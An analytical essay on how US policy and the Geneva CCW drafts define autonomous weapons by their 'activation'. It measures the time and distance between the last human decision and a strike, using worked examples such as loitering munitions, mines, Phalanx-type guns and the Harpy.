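# The Activation of Autonomous Weapons and the Gap Between Human Decision and Machine Strike

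## What "once activated" means in definitions of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can find a target and strike it without a person approving that particular strike. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself, entered service in 1980, and from the early 1990s the Israeli drone Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), militaries have so far mostly aimed such systems at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine-learned image recognition is changing that by letting weapons look for many more kinds of objects in many more kinds of places.

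Governments have argued about limits on autonomous weapons for some twelve years, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the work there. Limiting a class of weapons requires defining it, and the most familiar definition refers to the moment of activation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that the Geneva debate has historically dealt with weapons that, "once activated", select and engage targets with no further human intervention. This wording does not specify which act activates a weapon, or how long afterwards and how far away a strike can still fall under that act.

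### One munition, from loading to dive

In a made-up example, a crew prepares a loitering munition, an expendable flying weapon that waits or searches over an area before diving on a target. At 9:00 the crew loads a target profile, the stored description (such as a radar signature or an image pattern) that an object must match before the weapon will strike it. The crew also enters a search area, where the weapon may look for targets and strike them. This is usually much smaller than the area the weapon could reach on its fuel. The crew launches the munition at 10:00, and at 10:40 it starts to circle over its search area, 60 kilometres away. Nothing matches the profile until 12:50, when the sensor picks up a vehicle that does. A minute later the munition dives into the vehicle.

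The crew chose a type of vehicle, a search area and a time of day, but no one chose that particular vehicle. They chose the type when they loaded the profile at 9:00, and until the launch at 10:00 they could still swap the profile, move the search area or leave the munition on its rail. The launch fixed where and when the sensor would look, and therefore which actual vehicles it could encounter. It was the last human action that affected the result.

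The decision-to-strike gap is the time and distance between the last human decision that shaped what the weapon may strike and the strike itself. Here, that decision came at 10:00 and the strike at 12:51, so the gap is 2 hours 51 minutes and roughly 60 kilometres.

Activation is the human act after which a weapon can select and engage targets without a further human decision. In the example it is the launch, though with other weapons it can be harder to identify. Engagement is the weapon's application of force to a particular person or object, which in the example is the dive. Military usage of "engagement" is often looser. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a whole sequence of actions, from detection onwards, that ends with an attack on the intended target. By that definition, the engagement in the example had begun by 12:50 at the latest, before the weapon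 struck anything.

People make many choices in such a strike, all of them early. Sari, who teaches international law at Exeter, describes how NATO narrows a pool of possible targets in stages. Political leaders approve the kinds of target, analysts develop individual candidates, reviewers check that each is lawful, and commanders rank them. The operators about to attack must then confirm that the object in front of them is the approved one. The munition in the example replaces that last check by matching an object against a profile. There are no individual candidates either, since the crew approved only a type of target. Sari expects autonomous weapons to do mostly this kind of work, near the end of the process, for the foreseeable future.

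In practice, the gap between activation and strike can be very short. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a 2026 demonstration in which a person pressed a button to start a Swedish loitering munition. The munition then searched for about 200 seconds within limits that people had set, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the best target and attacked it. The whole mission took under 320 seconds, and a pilot stood by in case it went wrong.

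A weapon can also work this way with no pilot standing by. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators launched several drones in July 2026 towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had no antennas to reach an operator, and nobody had designated a target, so the last human decision was to send them to that location. Software in one drone homed in on something it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three people. The account rests on Ukrainian officers and on specialists who examined the wreckage and read the code, so its explanation of how the drone found its target is better supported than most battlefield claims of autonomy.

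### The American definition

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". "Once activated" separates the time before activation from the time after it, and "further" implies that an operator intervened in the earlier period. An operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the weapon must be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition does not explain what "activated" means.

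The same directive also uses "once activated" to define semi-autonomous weapons, so the phrase doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from them. As Sari quotes the definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, is intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), written for the US Congress, gives "fire and forget" missiles as an example. A missile that an operator fires at one chosen ship is therefore activated just as the Harpy is. Activation marks the start of the machine's part in both cases, and the two weapons differ in whether a person picked the target beforehand.

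A weapon with an operator override still counts as autonomous under the directive. The Pentagon calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, meaning one that can strike without further approval while an operator watches and can step in. The test is whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention, and an operator's option to intervene does not change that ability. If the crew in the example had a radio link and a stop button, but watched the screen at 12:50 and did not press the button, the strike would be the same and the directive would still class the weapon as autonomous.

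The definition may change. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, reports that a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. It argues for defining the existing classes more precisely instead of rewriting the definitions entirely. In October 2026, Hindustan Times still cited the "once activated" wording as US policy, so the 2023 text is the one to use.

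### A definition by what the user does not know

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, more simply defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". This definition does not specify a starting moment. In an explanation quoted in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, the ICRC instead emphasizes that sensor information triggers the strike on the basis of a generalized target profile, and that the user therefore "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time and place.

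This fits the example fairly well, since at 10:00 the crew knew the type of vehicle and the patch of ground, but not which vehicle would be hit, on which road, or that it would happen at 12:51. Unlike activation, which either has or has not happened, such ignorance comes in degrees. The Swedish crew knew to within about five minutes when their munition would strike. But the ICRC's definition treats a user who is unsure by minutes the same as one who is unsure by half a day.

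### How the Geneva drafts dropped the phrase

The GGE started from something close to the American formula. Its Chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, ran the discussions from 2024 to 2026 on a "rolling text", successive drafts of elements for an international instrument. Article 36 reproduced the July 2024 version with its own comments. More versions followed in November 2024 and in March, May and September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, no longer contains the activation phrase.

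It did not come back in the final report, which gives the definition in paragraph 25. The wording of that paragraph was still under discussion shortly before the group adopted the report. The documents page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a sheet of the Chair's suggestions on it dated 31 August 2026, four days before adoption. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, analyses the adopted wording.

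| Version | Starting point | Which human involvement must be missing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "after activation" | "without further intervention by a human operator" | Article 36 |
| December 2025 | none | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | GGE on LAWS |
| June 2026 | none | "without intervention by a human operating the system" | Sari |
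| September 2026 | none | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | EJIL: Talk! |

Under the 2024 wording, a weapon is autonomous if it can do everything that remains to be done after activation without a person, whatever people did beforehand. Under the December 2025 wording, the classification depends on whether a person took part in identifying, selecting or engaging the target, before or after activation.

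This creates a difficulty that the old phrase had avoided, because people are always involved in some way. The crew in the example chose a type of vehicle, so if "selecting a target" includes choosing the category, a human did part of the selecting. Sari shows that the GGE went back and forth between this broad reading and a narrow one, on which selection means only finding the particular object. If the broad reading is taken literally, hardly any weapon selects its targets without a human, so the definition covers almost nothing. The December drafters addressed this with a sub-paragraph that keeps a weapon within the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

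The September 2026 report keeps a rule with the same effect. In den Bosch told delegates before the report's adoption that the rule covers a system if the attackers choose only a category of target and the system works out which objects in that category to hit, but not a weapon sent at a specific formation that the attackers picked out themselves. The United Nations has published an automatic transcript of the session, which is not an official record.

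The added wording covers the target's parameters, but it may not cover the search area and time. A government could therefore argue that its munition falls outside the definition because the crew took a real part in identifying the target by setting a very small area and a very short time window. The phrase "after activation" would have ruled out this argument, because the crew sets both before launch.

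Under the 2026 text, the answer has to come from the word "capable". Paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result. In den Bosch, the Chair, put on record that "is capable of" governs everything after it and that the purpose of the design does not matter. If that reading holds, the test is what the system can do, so a crew's actions on a particular occasion are irrelevant. But this is only a Chair's statement, and a government that disliked it could try to reopen the point in a negotiation.

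A definition based on capability can also cover some weapons that strike only with an operator's approval. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that it strikes only after an operator makes the final decision. Just Security treats such a drone as semi-autonomous in practice because it holds that a weapon becomes autonomous partly through "the choice to let it do so". Under In den Bosch's reading, the definition would seem to cover the Altius regardless of that choice.

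The opposite case is a munition that cannot fire until an operator presses "confirm", where the operator presses it every time without looking. The 2024 draft expressly included weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation". The December 2025 text omits that sentence, so such a munition seems to fall outside the definition, because it cannot strike alone. I think this is the most worrying thing lost along with the phrase.

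There was still a case for dropping the phrase. Sari points to networks in which one sensor spots a candidate target, another node validates it and a third component fires, with the roles changing from strike to strike. Nobody activates such a network at a single moment, so a definition that required one would fit it badly. In den Bosch later told states that the definition was meant to withstand the test of time, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But paragraph 25 no longer marks any point from which to start counting, whereas under "after activation" governments could at least argue over whether counting began at arming or at launch.

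The ICRC (2026) called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. So far the paragraph is not binding. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that the CCW's Review Conference agreed in November 2026 to two more years of work but did not open negotiations on binding rules. The article still describes the weapons under discussion as ones that attack "once activated".

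### A minute or nine hours

None of these definitions sets a limit on search time or distance. A missile that switches on its own seeker and searches for one minute at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres. A drone that searches for nine hours at 180 kilometres an hour covers 1,620. If both look for anything that matches a stored profile, and nobody picked out a particular target for either, both are autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's wording and the GGE's. The Pentagon plainly meant to include missiles, since the directive's scope clause, in the annotated text from CNAS (2023), covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection".

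One can defend leaving numbers out of a definition, since its purpose is to identify a kind of weapon. Manufacturers could avoid a one-hour threshold, for example, by building weapons that operate for fifty-nine minutes. Limits on time and area can sit in separate rules, as they do in the Geneva drafts and the Pentagon's directive. The Congressional Research Service (2024) summarises the directive as requiring weapons to keep their engagements within a geographic area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to break off or get more input from the operator. But this standard depends on the intentions of the people using the weapon, so a nine-hour search meets it if the commander intends the drone to search for that long.

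## Which human act counts as activation

People do several things to an autonomous weapon before it strikes, and more than one of them could count as activating it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines activation as "the point at which the system no longer requires human intervention" to select and engage targets. Activation is therefore the last human act without which the weapon could not have struck. For the loitering munition that a crew launched at 10:00 and that hit a vehicle at 12:51, this was the launch, but the act is harder to identify for other weapons.

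### Five candidates

The earliest act that could count as activation is programming the target profile. In an article for the Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari describes this process for the Harpy. Its designers and operators decided that hostile air-defence radars were lawful targets, built a library of their signals and fixed how confident a match must be. They know a lot about radars in general but not what will be near the weapon when it flies. As Sari puts it, a person can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the thing in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. If programming were activation, a Harpy in a warehouse would already be activated, and some gaps between decision and strike would last years. Still, programming does more than any later act to determine what kind of object the weapon may hit.

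Arming makes the warhead able to explode. A technician or crew member usually starts the process, though in many missiles a mechanism completes it automatically after launch. The person who arms a weapon knows its condition but may know nothing about the target area. Arming also has little to do with target selection, which depends on the sensor and software, so a weapon can be armed without searching for targets, or search while unarmed. Arming doesn't work as a general definition of activation, because a crew can arm a munition and then leave it on its rail.

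Launch, or release from an aircraft, is the natural choice of activation for most flying weapons. CNAS describes an early case, the American Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo, which first saw combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it into the sea, where its hydrophones listened for a German submarine and guided the torpedo to it with no further input from the aircrew. The person who launches a weapon normally has the newest information in the chain about the enemy's position, the weather and the movements of friendly forces. If launch is the activation, the time counted from activation includes transit, when the weapon cannot yet strike. In the example, transit took 40 minutes of the 2 hours 51 minutes.

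Software starts the search when the weapon enters the search area at 10:40, by comparing its position with a stored boundary. Counting from that moment would exclude the transit, cutting the gap to 2 hours 11 minutes and removing most of its 60 kilometres, even though no one learned or decided anything between 10:00 and 10:40. Entry works as an activation only if the designers make a person part of it. For instance, the munition could arrive and do nothing until an operator orders it to start searching, in which case the order is the activation and the launch only transports the munition.

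The remaining candidate is switching a crewed system, such as the Phalanx gun, to automatic mode. The person on watch who does this can see the current radar picture and probably knows which friendly aircraft are up, but knows nothing about a missile that no one has fired yet. Unlike a launch, the switch can be reversed. The activation therefore lasts as long as the mode stays on, and someone else may be on watch by the time the gun fires.

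### A missile that finds its target in flight

Some missiles are fired before their seeker has detected a target, which is called lock-on after launch. The operator fires towards the target's expected location, and the missile finds the target on the way. The launch is clearly the last human act, but it is harder to say whether the missile is an autonomous weapon.

In September 2025 the United States submitted a working paper to the GGE, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, whose main passages Sari quotes. The paper treats a system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without an operator. Missiles that lock on after launch can do this, but the United States concluded that "it makes sense not to include them within the characterization of LAWS". It reasoned that the operator has generally already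 chosen a target and expects the missile to lock on to it. The ICRC similarly holds that automatic lock-on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

This argument depends heavily on what the operator expects. The seeker only compares the ships in a patch of sea with a stored profile, whatever the operator intended. If one ship fits, the missile will hit the intended ship, but if two fit, it will hit one of them and the operator won't have chosen which. Sari says that weapons of this sort don't choose between candidates, but that is true only if the operator has made sure there is just one. He nearly says so in a footnote, where he writes that the missile "shades into" the same group as the Harpy when the operator widens the release settings so that the seeker may take any member of a class within a search area. The missile and the launch button can be identical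 in both cases, so the moment of activation cannot separate a guided missile from an autonomous one.

### A mine laid in March

Suppose a soldier lays and arms an anti-vehicle mine beside a road on 1 March, and a truck sets it off on 22 March. The strike comes 21 days after the soldier's act, in the same place. There is little dispute about which act activated the mine. The ICRC points out that under Amended Protocol II, the CCW's rules on mines, laying a mine triggers several rules that usually apply to attacks.

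Sources disagree about whether a mine selects anything. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, since a sensor triggers them and weight can serve as a target profile like any other. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, citing the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, also describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they work without operator input once emplaced. Sari disagrees, arguing that a mine typically applies no discriminating criteria and compares no alternatives, so it reacts to whatever arrives.

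The American working paper avoids this dispute by noting that the GGE's discussions have not focused on mines and booby-traps, for which Amended Protocol II "already provides a sound legal framework". That is a reason for having separate rules for mines, and Amended Protocol II does limit how long some of them may stay live. But it isn't a reason to think that a mine is not activated, or that three weeks is a short time for a decision to stand. If anything, a mine is the clearest case of an old decision producing a new strike, because the soldier chooses a spot on a road and the target is whatever traffic later sets the mine off.

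### A gun left in automatic mode

A base switches its defensive gun to automatic at 8:00 a.m. on Monday, and the gun shoots down a drone at 3:00 a.m. on Thursday. If Monday's switch counts as the activation, the gap between activation and strike is 67 hours. The officer on duty on Thursday then did not activate the gun, despite knowing far more about that night than Monday's operator could have.

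The ICRC's rule suggests that a change of watch is a new activation only if the gun would otherwise drop back to manual, because then the weapon needs a person again before it can fire. If the gun stays in automatic mode whether or not anyone signs for it, Monday's act is still the one that counts. One could instead count every change of watch, since the incoming officer takes over the gun and decides to leave it on. But then glancing at the screen and doing nothing would also count, and the gap for any supervised weapon would always be close to zero.

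Governments also disagree about whether such a gun is autonomous. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the GGE that the Phalanx detects targets by parameters that its controller has set, but cannot both detect and select a target on its own reasoning, as Sari recounts. On that view, switching the gun to automatic never makes it an autonomous weapon. The United States, in a submission under UN General Assembly resolution 78/241, said that its definitions depend on whether the people who employ a weapon "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets", not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. A crew that puts a gun in automatic mode is relying on it in this way, however simple the software. The US test explains fairly well why the switch matters, because the crew no longer has to select and engage targets itself and can do something else.

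### A carrier with munitions aboard

In an invented example of nested activation, a large drone carries four small loitering munitions. A crew launches the drone at 6:00. The drone releases one munition at 8:30, which strikes at 8:34, and another at 14:00, which strikes at 14:06.

The gaps between human decision and strike are four and six minutes if counted from release, but 2 hours 34 minutes and 8 hours 6 minutes if counted from the launch of the carrier. Counting from release would make an army look more careful, even though the strikes are the same.

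Whether it may do so depends on whether the carrier's software or an operator releases the munitions. If the software picks the time and place, no human act occurs at 8:30 or 14:00, and the launch at 6:00 activates every munition aboard, including the two still in the bay. If a munition can leave only when an operator orders it out, the order activates that munition. The operator may give that order knowing only that the carrier has reached a release point, and not what the munition will find there. One order can also cover all four munitions, and the last of them then has the longest gap between activation and strike.

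The Geneva wording makes it harder to split a carrier and its munitions into separate, short-lived systems. The June 2026 rolling text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons" and technological components, so the carrier and its munitions can be treated as a single system. On 31 August the Chair proposed describing the components as operating together. South Africa supported this because it would suit functions that several systems perform together, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC's rule for weapons that strike more than once gives a related result, because it treats each engagement as a separate attack but dates all of them from the human activation. If the software releases the munitions, the carrier's two strikes are two attacks that both began at 6:00.

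### What sub-paragraph 1A excludes

Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon already stayed within the definition when people chose only a category of target. In March 2026 the drafters added a sentence that was in sub-paragraph 1A of the rolling text by June. It excludes a system from the definition when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that the system will engage. This excludes the missile fired at one chosen ship but not the Harpy, which is sent to look for any hostile radar. It does not exclude the mine either, since nobody determined which truck would come. Anyone who wants mines left out of the definition has to rely on Sari's argument about selection or the American argument about Amended Protocol II.

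Sari wants states to keep the exclusion, and he gives the strongest argument for doing so. The law requires attackers to verify that what they are about to hit is a military objective. They can finish this check before launch, down to confirming that a particular object is the right one, only if they pick the target themselves. If the weapon picks it, there is no particular object to confirm before launch. The exclusion therefore divides weapons by whether people were able to do the checking. States also have a practical reason to keep it, since homing missiles are widely used and few governments want rules on autonomous weapons to govern all of them.

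The argument against rests on the purpose of the definition. France told the GGE in September 2025 that the characterisation "should remain wide reaching", and several delegations said that a weapon inside it is not thereby prohibited, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. The prohibitions are in another part of the draft. If that is right, including a homing missile would place some duties of care on its owner, and wrongly excluding a missile that searches for its target would be a much more serious error.

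It is also unclear how large a "group of targets" can be. Norway, after talking to the Chair, told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that it understands a specific target to include one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road also counts, even if nobody has singled out the individual tanks. But the exclusion does not apply if the operator has identified enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield. Oddly, this makes a weapon autonomous when it is sent after three individually identified people, but not when it is sent after an unexamined column of tanks. Norway's reading does keep the exclusion tied to one place and time, which is probably the point of it.

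The June wording does not limit the time between determining the target and striking it. If a planner picked out a convoy at dawn and a weapon hit it at dusk, the weapon would still be excluded. Brazil objected to this, and Norway agreed that picking a specific target should not be enough unless people had also determined the conditions of the engagement. The Chair responded with a draft requiring people to determine the target "and the moment of engagement".

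Few delegations liked that phrase, for quite different reasons:

- Israel wanted it deleted. Once people have determined the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", and the exact moment adds nothing.
- Japan doubted that anyone could fix the moment precisely and preferred the American alternative, "timing of attack".
- China pointed out that weapons triggered passively have existed since the First World War and that their operators can never know the moment. Requiring it would pull many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.
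- The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement", which Norway, Canada, Denmark and South Africa supported. Singapore answered that no state can determine circumstances, only anticipate them, and suggested that attackers should "take into account the anticipated circumstances".

Singapore's version is the easiest to comply with and the weakest, because anyone who launches a weapon has some expectation about the circumstances. The British version is more demanding, but Singapore is right that an operator does not control the weather or the enemy. None of these proposals gives a number, or even a comparison, for judging when a determination has become too old to exclude the weapon.

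The rule also has a structural problem, because the main sentence of the June text concerns what a weapon can do, while the exclusion concerns what people did before a particular attack. A missile with a widened seeker setting might count as autonomous on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, when its crew fires it at one identified ship. This is tolerable for rules on use, which apply attack by attack anyway. It is a problem for rules on development or sale, because nobody has determined a target when a factory ships the missile.

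### A physical event or a human decision

These cases involve two tests of activation. The first treats activation as a physical change in the weapon's state that an engineer could find in a log, such as a seeker turning on or a mode switch turning, and the second treats it as the last human decision that fixes what may be struck. For the simple loitering munition, both occur at launch, unless the search counts as starting only at the boundary. In the other cases, they occur at different times.

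| Weapon | Physical event | Last decision fixing what may be struck |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a chosen ship | Seeker comes on during flight | Choice of that ship, before launch |
| Mine | Arming, sometimes after a built-in delay | Decision to lay it at that spot |
| Gun in automatic mode for days | Monday's mode switch | Latest change to its settings, perhaps on Wednesday |
| Carrier whose software releases munitions | Each release | Launch of the carrier |

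The difference can also appear when the equipment is simple and the chain of command is long. Suppose a headquarters settles the profile, the search area and the launch time at 20:00, and a soldier presses the button at 10:00 the next morning as ordered. The event is the soldier's act, but the soldier decided nothing about what the munition could hit. For a strike at 12:51, the gap is 2 hours 51 minutes measured from the button press and 16 hours 51 minutes measured from the decision. Sub-paragraph 1A supports measuring from the decision, since it allows the determination to be made by those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out.

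A physical event is easy to prove, and investigators will often have little other evidence. But manufacturers decide which events a weapon goes through. If a missile flies inert for an hour and switches on ten seconds from its target, the physical test gives a gap of ten seconds, even though no one has learned anything more since launch. The decision test tracks what people knew, but applying it requires evidence from witnesses and orders, as well as some agreement about which decisions count.

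It helps to tie activation to a human act that the weapon physically requires, so that it has a name and a time attached, but to measure the gap from the decision. For the gun, activation is then Monday's switch. If the crew narrowed its firing sector at 15:00 on Wednesday, the gap for the 3:00 shot on Thursday is 12 hours instead of 67. Even 12 hours understates the gap if the crew cut off part of the sky to the north and the drone came from the south, because Wednesday's decision did not change the gun's coverage to the south. The last person to have thought about that direction may have been Monday's operator.

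## How long and how far existing weapons act after the last human decision

Measuring the gap between the last human decision and the strike in a real attack requires the times of both, and armies rarely publish both. Manufacturers do publish how far a weapon can fly and how long it can stay in the air, which gives the longest possible gap. The actual gap may be much shorter, since a munition with nine hours of fuel may hit a target twenty minutes after launch.

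Even these figures need care, because brochures and news reports tend to confuse endurance, loitering time and range. Endurance is the total time a weapon can stay in the air, and loitering time is the part of it left once the weapon reaches its search area. Range can mean either how far the weapon can fly on its fuel or how far from the launcher it still works, which may depend on a radio link.

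### Drones that fly the last stretch alone

Operators steer many of the small attack drones in Ukraine by video from an onboard camera. The radio link tends to fail close to the target, because jammers are placed near likely targets and because buildings and trees block the signal as the drone descends. With terminal homing, the operator marks a target in the video, and software steers the drone to keep it in the centre of the frame for the rest of the flight, even if the link is lost.

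If an operator marks a particular truck from one kilometre away, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour reaches it 36 seconds later. The truck can't get far in that time, but a pedestrian could walk up to it.

The same camera and processor can also run software that searches for anything resembling a stored pattern. The Russian drones that flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seem to have worked this way. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour needs a little over eight minutes to cover the 14 kilometres from the front line, so the gap was probably at least several minutes. That is short compared with the weapons below, yet nobody chose the object that the software homed in on, so a short gap does not show that a person picked the target.

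### The HARM and the cost of a wasted missile

An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radio waves that a radar sends out. The best-known American one is the HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile). Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in the CNAS working paper *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, compare it with the Harpy, which attacks the same kind of target. From a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, they calculate that the HARM flies for about four and a half minutes. For the Harpy they use 500 kilometres and 185 kilometres an hour, which gives a flight time of at least 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long.

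Scharre and Horowitz distinguish loitering munitions from guided missiles by the freedom each has in time and space. They accept that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a missile's, and that a missile which locks on after launch may also recognise only a class of target. A HARM that arrives where no radar is transmitting has no time to look elsewhere, so the crew has to know of a specific radar before firing to avoid wasting the missile.

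They make the same point with the German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War. After launch it ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on the hydrophones that steered it towards a ship's propellers. A submarine could have fired one into an empty sea to look for a ship, but crews fired it at ships they had already found, because anything else wasted a torpedo. Similarly, a modern pilot who fires an air-to-air missile that locks on after launch relies on tactics and procedures to ensure that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view.

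The argument is that a weapon with a short flight time is useless unless a person has already found the target, so its users will choose the target themselves. This is convincing for a scarce and expensive missile, but less so for cheap drones. An army with thousands of them can afford to send several towards a place where there might be a target, and lose most of them without hitting anything. The Zaporizhzhia drones look like an example. Scharre and Horowitz wrote before such drones were common, but they did insist on considering how an army uses a weapon as well as its specifications. By that standard, the HARM's four and a half minutes of flight are reassuring because of how air forces fire it.

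### Hours of flight to a fixed place

A weapon can fly for hours without a machine choosing its target. Some cruise missiles, as Scharre and Horowitz note, fly for up to several hours towards a location that a person chose, so the gap between decision and strike can be that long. The planners pick the building, but they have to guess who will be in or near it when the missile arrives, based on the nature of the target and a general estimate of the risk to civilians there.

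Some of these missiles have a data link. The American Block IV Tomahawk land-attack missile can take a new target in flight, so the time between the last human decision and the strike may be much shorter than the missile's flight time. Crews cannot recall a fire-and-forget missile that lacks such a link. Scharre and Horowitz add that very long flights suit fixed targets better than vehicles or ships, because a moving target will usually have left by the time the missile arrives.

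Loitering munitions overcome that limitation by staying in the area until a suitable target appears. They combine the long flight of a cruise missile with a seeker that accepts any target of a given class, which gives them the longest gaps between human decision and strike of any airborne weapon.

### A Harpy flight, step by step

The Harpy is the clearest case because its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), does not claim that anyone supervises it. The sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and calls it fire and forget. IAI's product page adds that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location", whereas a HARM crew needs that intelligence.

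The SIPRI study *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the steps by which weapons of this family attack radars. In an invented example, a battery 240 kilometres from the area it has to cover launches one Harpy at 6:00. The crew has already programmed the route, the area in which the weapon may strike, and rules for ranking targets, such as putting a long-range air-defence radar before a short-range one. The library of radar signals that the weapon will accept was compiled even earlier.

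The Harpy flies out on satellite navigation or along its stored route. It averages 120 kilometres an hour, arrives at 8:00 and switches on its seeker. Until then it could not have struck a radar, even one it flew directly over. It now flies a search pattern and compares the signals it picks up with the library.

Suppose nothing matches until 13:40, when an air-defence crew in the area turns on its radar. The signal matches an entry near the top of the list, and the weapon dives into the radar. The gap is 7 hours 40 minutes, and the crew determined the time of the strike by switching the radar on.

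If no such signal appears, the weapon steers itself to a secondary target or crashes in a predetermined area, according to Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*, a report on the new version that IAI unveiled in 2016. The operator can load several such attack scenarios in advance. The crew therefore chooses the fallback before launch, and a strike on a secondary target may come near the end of the flight, when the crew's information is oldest.

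According to Ynetnews, a battery has a command vehicle and three launchers with 12 munitions each, and crews can launch the munitions together or separately. A single decision could therefore put all 36 munitions in the air.

Accounts of the Harpy often say that it breaks off its dive and resumes searching if the radar stops transmitting. IAI's brochures leave this unclear. They list "abort and re-attack capabilities" for the smaller Mini Harpy and an abort capability for the Harop, but neither for the Harpy. Whether it can do so matters because switching off the radar is the obvious defence against a weapon that follows its signal. If the Harpy can't break off, it might miss and hit the ground nearby. If it can resume its search, the same launch decision also covers a second attempt, possibly against a different radar.

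### How long a Harpy stays up

Published figures for the Harpy's endurance run from 2.7 to nine hours. Scharre and Horowitz calculated the lowest figure by dividing the weapon's maximum range by its top speed, but flying the same distance more slowly takes longer. At 120 kilometres an hour, the average speed Ynetnews gives for the newer version, flying 500 kilometres would take 4.2 hours.

The nine-hour figure first appears in the 2016 reporting on that newer version, the Harpy NG (for "new generation"). Ynetnews reported that it could fly for about nine hours, 40 per cent longer than the previous model. The old Harpy would then have had about 6.4 hours of flight time, far more than 2.7 hours. It would have flown about 770 kilometres in that time, so the 500 kilometres may be how far away it could operate rather than its total flight distance.

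Defense-Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike*, reporting on the same unveiling, gives the Harpy NG a loitering time of about six hours. Both figures could be right if nine hours is the whole flight and six is the time over the search area, which would leave three hours to fly about 360 kilometres at the average speed. This is a guess, and neither outlet explains its figure.

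IAI's 2025 brochure for the Harpy does not give its endurance in hours. It mentions only "longer range and extended loitering capability", which suggests that the weapon now sold simply as the Harpy is the new generation. There is indirect support for an endurance of nine hours. IAI said in 2016 that the Harpy NG puts a new radar seeker into the airframe of the Harop, and IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) gives that weapon an endurance of nine hours. Palladyne Aerospace & Defense's *HARPY*, a page from a company that markets the munition, also advertises missions of up to nine hours.

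Nine hours is therefore the best current figure for the maximum. Figures of two or three hours describe an older weapon or come from a rough calculation about one. At 120 kilometres an hour, a weapon would cover 1,080 kilometres in nine hours. But all these figures ultimately come from the maker or from people selling the product, who have an incentive to give large numbers. IAI also claims over 40 years of operational experience for the Harpy, which would mean it was in use by 1985, whereas Defense-Update says the first generation entered service in the early 1990s. Accounts of the same air show also differ. IAI announced up to two hours of loitering for the Green Dragon, a small electric munition shown beside the Harpy NG in Singapore, while Ynetnews reported 90 minutes.

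### The Harop, with an operator on the line

The Harop has the same airframe and nine-hour endurance, but it has an operator and uses a camera instead of a radar seeker. IAI describes it as "supervised by remote human-in-the-loop mission control". IAI also writes that it can search a designated area for targets "without prior intelligence", locate and identify them, plan a route and dive. Its targets include tanks, command posts, supply depots and unmanned boats, which are much harder to tell apart from civilian objects than a transmitting radar is.

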